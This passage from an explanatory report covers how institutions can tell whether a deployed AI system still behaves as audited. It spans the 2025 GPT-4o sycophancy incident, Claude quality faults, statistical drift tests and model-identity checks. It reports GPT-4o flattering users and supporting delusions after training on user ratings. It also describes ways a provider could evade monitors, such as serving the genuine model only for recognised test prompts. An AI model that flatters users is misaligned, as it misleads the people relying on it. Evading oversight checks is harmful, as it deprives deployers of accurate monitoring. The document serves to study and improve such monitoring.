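Many users together can notice a change that each might dismiss alone. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

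OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in standard evaluations and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval. The company also did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

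User feedback helped both to cause this fault and to reveal it. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. A user who rates one flattering reply may enjoy it, but the problem is easier to see after reading that the chatbot also called a stranger's terrible business plan brilliant. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so users had many replies to compare.

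### Which changes users can detect together

Other changes took much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026. The table compares four of these faults and changes with the GPT-4o update.

| Change | Began | Company began to correct it | What made it easier or harder to detect |
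|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | ChatGPT's users got it within two days, and it showed in ordinary replies |
| Some Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | At first it affected only 0.8% of requests to one model |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Users soon complained, but Anthropic had made the change on purpose |
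| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | It happened only in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code must write shorter messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Anthropic's first tests found no harm; a broader set showed a 3% drop |

The server fault shows how complaints about a real change can look random. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not catch the problem. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The fault became more noticeable after an unrelated change increased the share of that model's requests it affected, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

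Users also need the company to believe them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. A firm with its own records can answer that more easily than a user who only feels that the tool has got worse. Nolan cites the head of one security company, who said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic later said that specific, reproducible examples from users had helped it find the faults.

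Even accurate user reports don't show which audit findings have lapsed. Complaints about flattery are weak evidence of whether a model still refuses to help with weapons. The three Claude Code changes didn't affect the API, through which other software uses the same models. An auditor who repeated earlier tests through the API would have found nothing wrong, although people using Claude Code had a worse tool. A deployer could still rerun its own tests after a wave of complaints. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in 2023, posts on developer forums revealed an unannounced change in GPT-4 after about a week, while no monitoring system had raised an alert.

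Pooled reports work best when a sudden change affects many people and they can recognise it in the output. They work much less well for the recruiter. If more of her applicants start to have strong accents, the software hasn't changed and other employers have nothing to report. If Eightfold's transcription software gets worse for everyone, recruiters at 200 hospitals may each see a few more low-scoring candidates and blame the applicants. A gradual change would be even harder to notice, because there would be no particular day when the scores got worse.

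The nurses are better placed to notice, because they know what they said, but they don't normally see the transcript. Eightfold could show it to them after the interview and ask for corrections. Some would improve their answers, so the hospital would have to check corrections against the recording. But if 30 of 50 nurses at one hospital corrected the same kinds of words, the recruiter would know there was a problem with the software.

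## What can monitoring detect, and what escapes it?

If only three of the recruiter's 50 nurses corrected their transcripts, that could well be due to chance. A hospital network that pooled corrections from 1,000 interviews would expect about 29 garbled transcripts at the audited error rate, and 60 would be far too many to attribute to chance. Institutions can also look up what happened to people after a system judged them, compare this year's cases with last year's, and send a model the same test question every hour.

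### Testing for a fall in accuracy

Monitoring is simplest when the correct answers eventually become available. Suppose an audit found a tool to be 95% accurate, and a hospital wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 90%. The hospital takes a random sample of recent cases, finds the correct answers, counts the tool's errors and raises an alarm if there are too many to put down to chance. It has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed (here 5%) and how likely an alarm should be if accuracy really has fallen (here 80%, called the test's power). The number of cases it needs is then roughly

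n ≈ [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the error rate in the audit and p₁ is the error rate the hospital wants to detect. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, the hospital needs about 150 cases.

Rare failures take far more data to detect. To tell that a failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the hospital needs about 8,000 cases, in which it would expect eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. At 15 minutes a record, a doctor can review 150 in less than 40 hours, but 8,000 would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A hospital will probably learn about rare failures from incident reports long before it could detect them this way.

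These figures hold only if the audited error rate is exact. If the auditor also estimated it from a sample, both samples have to be larger, and telling 5% from 10% takes about 340 cases in each.

The outcomes needed to check a tool's predictions can also be missing or misleading. A hospital that screens nurses with a hiring tool never learns how the ones it rejected would have done the job. It could have a person interview 50 randomly chosen low scorers a year, which would at least show whether the tool rejects many candidates an interviewer would have hired. A good clinical tool can change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct alert then looks like a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the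 world around it, so some shift is a sign of success.

### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.7 points, to 94.3%. By the formula above, the hospital would need about 6,300 cases to detect the change.

If it tested that group separately, seven cases would be enough to detect the drop in accuracy. Two or more errors would occur only about 4% of the time at the old accuracy, but 84% of the time at the new one.

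The hospital may not know which group to test. If it divided its applicants into 50 groups and tested each at the 5% level, it would expect two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. It could lower the chance of a false alarm in each test to 0.1%, but would then need 16 cases from each group, or 800 in all, which is still far fewer than 6,300. However, the hospital can only test groups that it has thought of and can identify in its records, which rarely include applicants' accents.

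### Checking every day

An institution that monitors a tool will want to check it often, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests a fresh sample every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary test set to raise false alarms 10% of the time and repeated it as data accumulated. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%, although the underlying rate never changed. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks solves this, but makes each check much less likely to detect a real change.

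Sequential tests let an institution, such as a hospital, check a tool's error rate after every case. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* uses one approach, called "testing by betting". An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each case that the tool's error rate is above 5%. At fair odds, the gambler's money could grow by 95% after each error and shrink by 5% after each correct answer. If the error rate is 5%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at $20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks. If the error rate were 10% from the start, the gambler would reach $20 after roughly 160 cases on average, so the hospital loses little by checking daily.

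Podkopaev and Ramdas also add a tolerance. Their test calculates an upper limit for the error rate in the original data and a lower limit for the error rate in use, and raises an alarm only if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a margin the user sets, such as five percentage points. An auditor could use such a margin to define a "material" change in accuracy, a term that Brundage and colleagues did not define.

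A long good record can delay the alarm, though, because this test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If a tool has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and then 10%, the average passes 6% only after another 2,500 cases. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. But each new test could raise a false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases between false alarms, the hospital would have to set each test's limit at 0.01% instead of 5%. The gambler would then have to reach $10,000, which takes roughly 460 cases at a 10% error rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that tests of this kind take longer to detect smaller changes.

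### A few correct answers and many guesses

If correct labels are expensive, an institution can supplement them with labels from a second model. Suppose an AI judge flags 6% of 1,500 transcripts as garbled. Staff check another 100 by hand and find nine garbled, where the judge flagged five. The judge seems to undercount by about four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. The correction works even if the judge is inaccurate, but an inaccurate judge adds little precision.

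*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test based on this idea. One experiment monitored a small language model that answered test questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a test that used only the questions with correct answers supplied. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses, the alarm came at about step 450.

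In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, and the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with both correct answers and guesses, and 800 with correct answers alone. A method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which uses no correct answers, did not raise an alarm before the experiment ended. Adding guesses therefore shortened the delay by only about 40 steps, and all the delays were long for tests that generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

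### Monitoring without outcomes

A hospital may have to wait months for correct answers, but it sees the inputs at once. It can use a two-sample test to check whether the current inputs and the audited ones could plausibly come from the same population. For a feature such as age, it can just compare averages, and for recordings or free text, it can train a classifier to tell the audited inputs from the current ones.

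Many differences that such tests detect are harmless. Suppose 50% of the 10,000 applicants in an audit were women, compared with 52% of the next 10,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests, but a tool equally accurate for men and women would work as well as before.

People are also poor at guessing which differences matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits to one side. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error rate beyond the tolerance, though to a person it is arguably the mildest of the three changes.

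Other methods try to estimate accuracy directly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses the model's confidence scores. Suppose a model got 900 of 1,000 audited cases right. The method finds the score that 900 of those cases exceeded, say 0.7. If only 820 of the next 1,000 cases score above 0.7, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 82%. In tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

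*ALSA* (2025) compared several estimators of this kind, including two versions of its own method, which uses the model's raw scores. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the tests on image classifiers.

| Test images | Average confidence | Garg and colleagues' threshold | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, first set | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
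| New photographs, second set | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, 10 categories | 6.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, 100 categories | 9.5 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

None of these methods was best on all four sets. ALSA-E was almost exactly right on one set of new photographs but off by more than seven points on one set of corrupted ones. An error that large is too big for a hospital that wants to detect a fall of five points, and the hospital can't tell in advance which method will suit its data. The choice of method can matter even more in medicine. In tests on heart scans in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the average error ranged from about 3 to 62 points, depending on the method and the confidence score it used.

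An institution can also run a second model on the same cases and count how often the two disagree. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 12% of cases, the worse model has an error rate of at least 6%. Agreement is less informative, since two speech recognisers trained on similar recordings may make the same errors with the same accent. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the monitored model's accuracy from how well it agrees with a combination of its own outputs and those of a general-purpose model. The paper reports better estimates than methods that rely on the monitored model alone, whose biases grow when conditions change.

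### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

All these methods fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict missed appointments from each patient's age, distance from the clinic and booking date. The model flags 200 of every 1,000 appointments, and patients miss 120 of those 200. Then the town opens a bus route past the clinic, and patients miss only 40 of every 200 flagged appointments. The patients are no older and live no further away, so the model flags the same people with the same confidence. A second model trained on the same records would agree with it as often as before. Every monitor that doesn't use outcomes would give the same reading, although the share of correct flags has fallen from 60% to 20%.

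Better statistics can't solve this problem. Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knew everything about the original cases and the new inputs would need assumptions to calculate any given model's accuracy. Those assumptions must leave just one possible relation between inputs and outcomes in the new setting. If two are possible, some model will be right more often under one than under the other, and the inputs can't show which one holds.

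For the same reason, no single method works for every kind of shift. In the earlier example of a medical test that moved from a clinic to the general population, the same data gave an error rate of 6% or 10%, depending on whether the analyst assumed a shift in inputs or in prevalence. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most estimators assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes does not change, and that population changes and data faults can occur together. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients in the same month that its laboratory changes the units of a blood test.

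A monitor with a few correct answers can detect changes that it would miss with unlimited inputs alone. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a case in which the inputs stay the same but some of the correct answers change at random. The monitor then has only one error rate to estimate, which the clinic could do by checking whether a few dozen flagged patients turned up.

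Label-free methods are still useful for deciding when to look more closely, because they take little effort to run and respond quickly. If one raises an alarm, the hospital can check an extra 150 cases. It should also check some cases on a fixed schedule, since the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### Is the audited model still running?

Institutions can also check whether the provider still serves the model that the auditor tested. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares commercial services with reference copies of the open models they claim to run. The test sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, collects about ten replies per prompt from each, and measures how often two replies have the same character in the same position. If replies from the same source match each other significantly better than they match replies from the other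 source, the service is probably not running the model as published.

In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, a version of this test had a median power of 77%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had published. One service differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.)

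But a difference in output only roughly indicates a difference in quality. On programming tasks, the measured distance between services' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Other tests detect changes over time without a reference copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method works only for services that reveal word probabilities, about 23% of those the researchers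 could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the text of a model's replies. It relies on prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because even a slight change in the model tends to shift those odds. Over 23 days, the method detected lasting changes in eight of 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

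Both methods can detect fine-tuning on a single example, but neither shows what changed or whether the change matters. A harmless software update could set off an alarm, and the deployer would have to rerun its own tests to find out whether the model still behaved acceptably.

### Partial swaps and evasion

Detecting a swap is harder if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also differ from one another, for example in how much randomness they allow in replies. When calibrated to allow for such differences and given 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao's test never detected a provider that replaced 10% of replies.

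*API-TAIL* offers a test that adjusts for differences affecting all replies, then counts replies that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. When 10% of replies came from a different model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It falsely flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. The test also requires a copy of the claimed model, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

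*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers of AI models, adds that passing it doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a similar deception with 1,500 small classifiers by having the developer sometimes report the model's answer to a different input. Access to the models' internals was decisive for detecting this, whereas more queries and computing power mattered more for measuring a fairness gap. Large language models may behave differently, but the result suggests that outsiders who see only text would struggle to catch a provider trying to deceive them.

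### Proof from the provider

A provider could instead prove which model it is running by attaching a cryptographic proof to each reply. The proof is a piece of data that could only have come from running that model, and customers could check it without seeing the model. These proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite an early system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a later one that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. They also describe TOPLOC, a method that needs less computation and creates a compact fingerprint of the model's calculations. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation.

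Hardware attestation can quickly show whether an AI system's software has changed since its audit. A chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the loaded software changes, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. If the auditor had recorded the hash of the audited version, a hospital using the system could compare the two codes automatically every day. The hospital would have to trust the chip's maker, and the hash would have to cover everything that shapes the system's replies. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X that involved changes to its system prompt, which a hash of the model alone would not have detected.

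### The same model in new conditions

Even a perfect proof of identity shows only which version is running and, at best, how it is configured. The recruiter's hospital could run exactly the audited software and still get more garbled interviews, because more of its applicants have strong accents. The clinic's appointment model would also pass any identity check after the bus route opened.

The provider controls the model and the hospital has the outcome data, so they have to watch for different changes. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly argue that no single auditor can see everything that matters about a complex system.

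How soon a deployer notices a problem depends largely on how soon it gets correct answers to check the system against. The clinic learns on the day of the appointment whether the patient turned up. The recruiter's hospital can check transcripts against recordings within a few days. But it would need at least a year to learn whether high scorers become good nurses, and by then Eightfold may have replaced the model that scored them.
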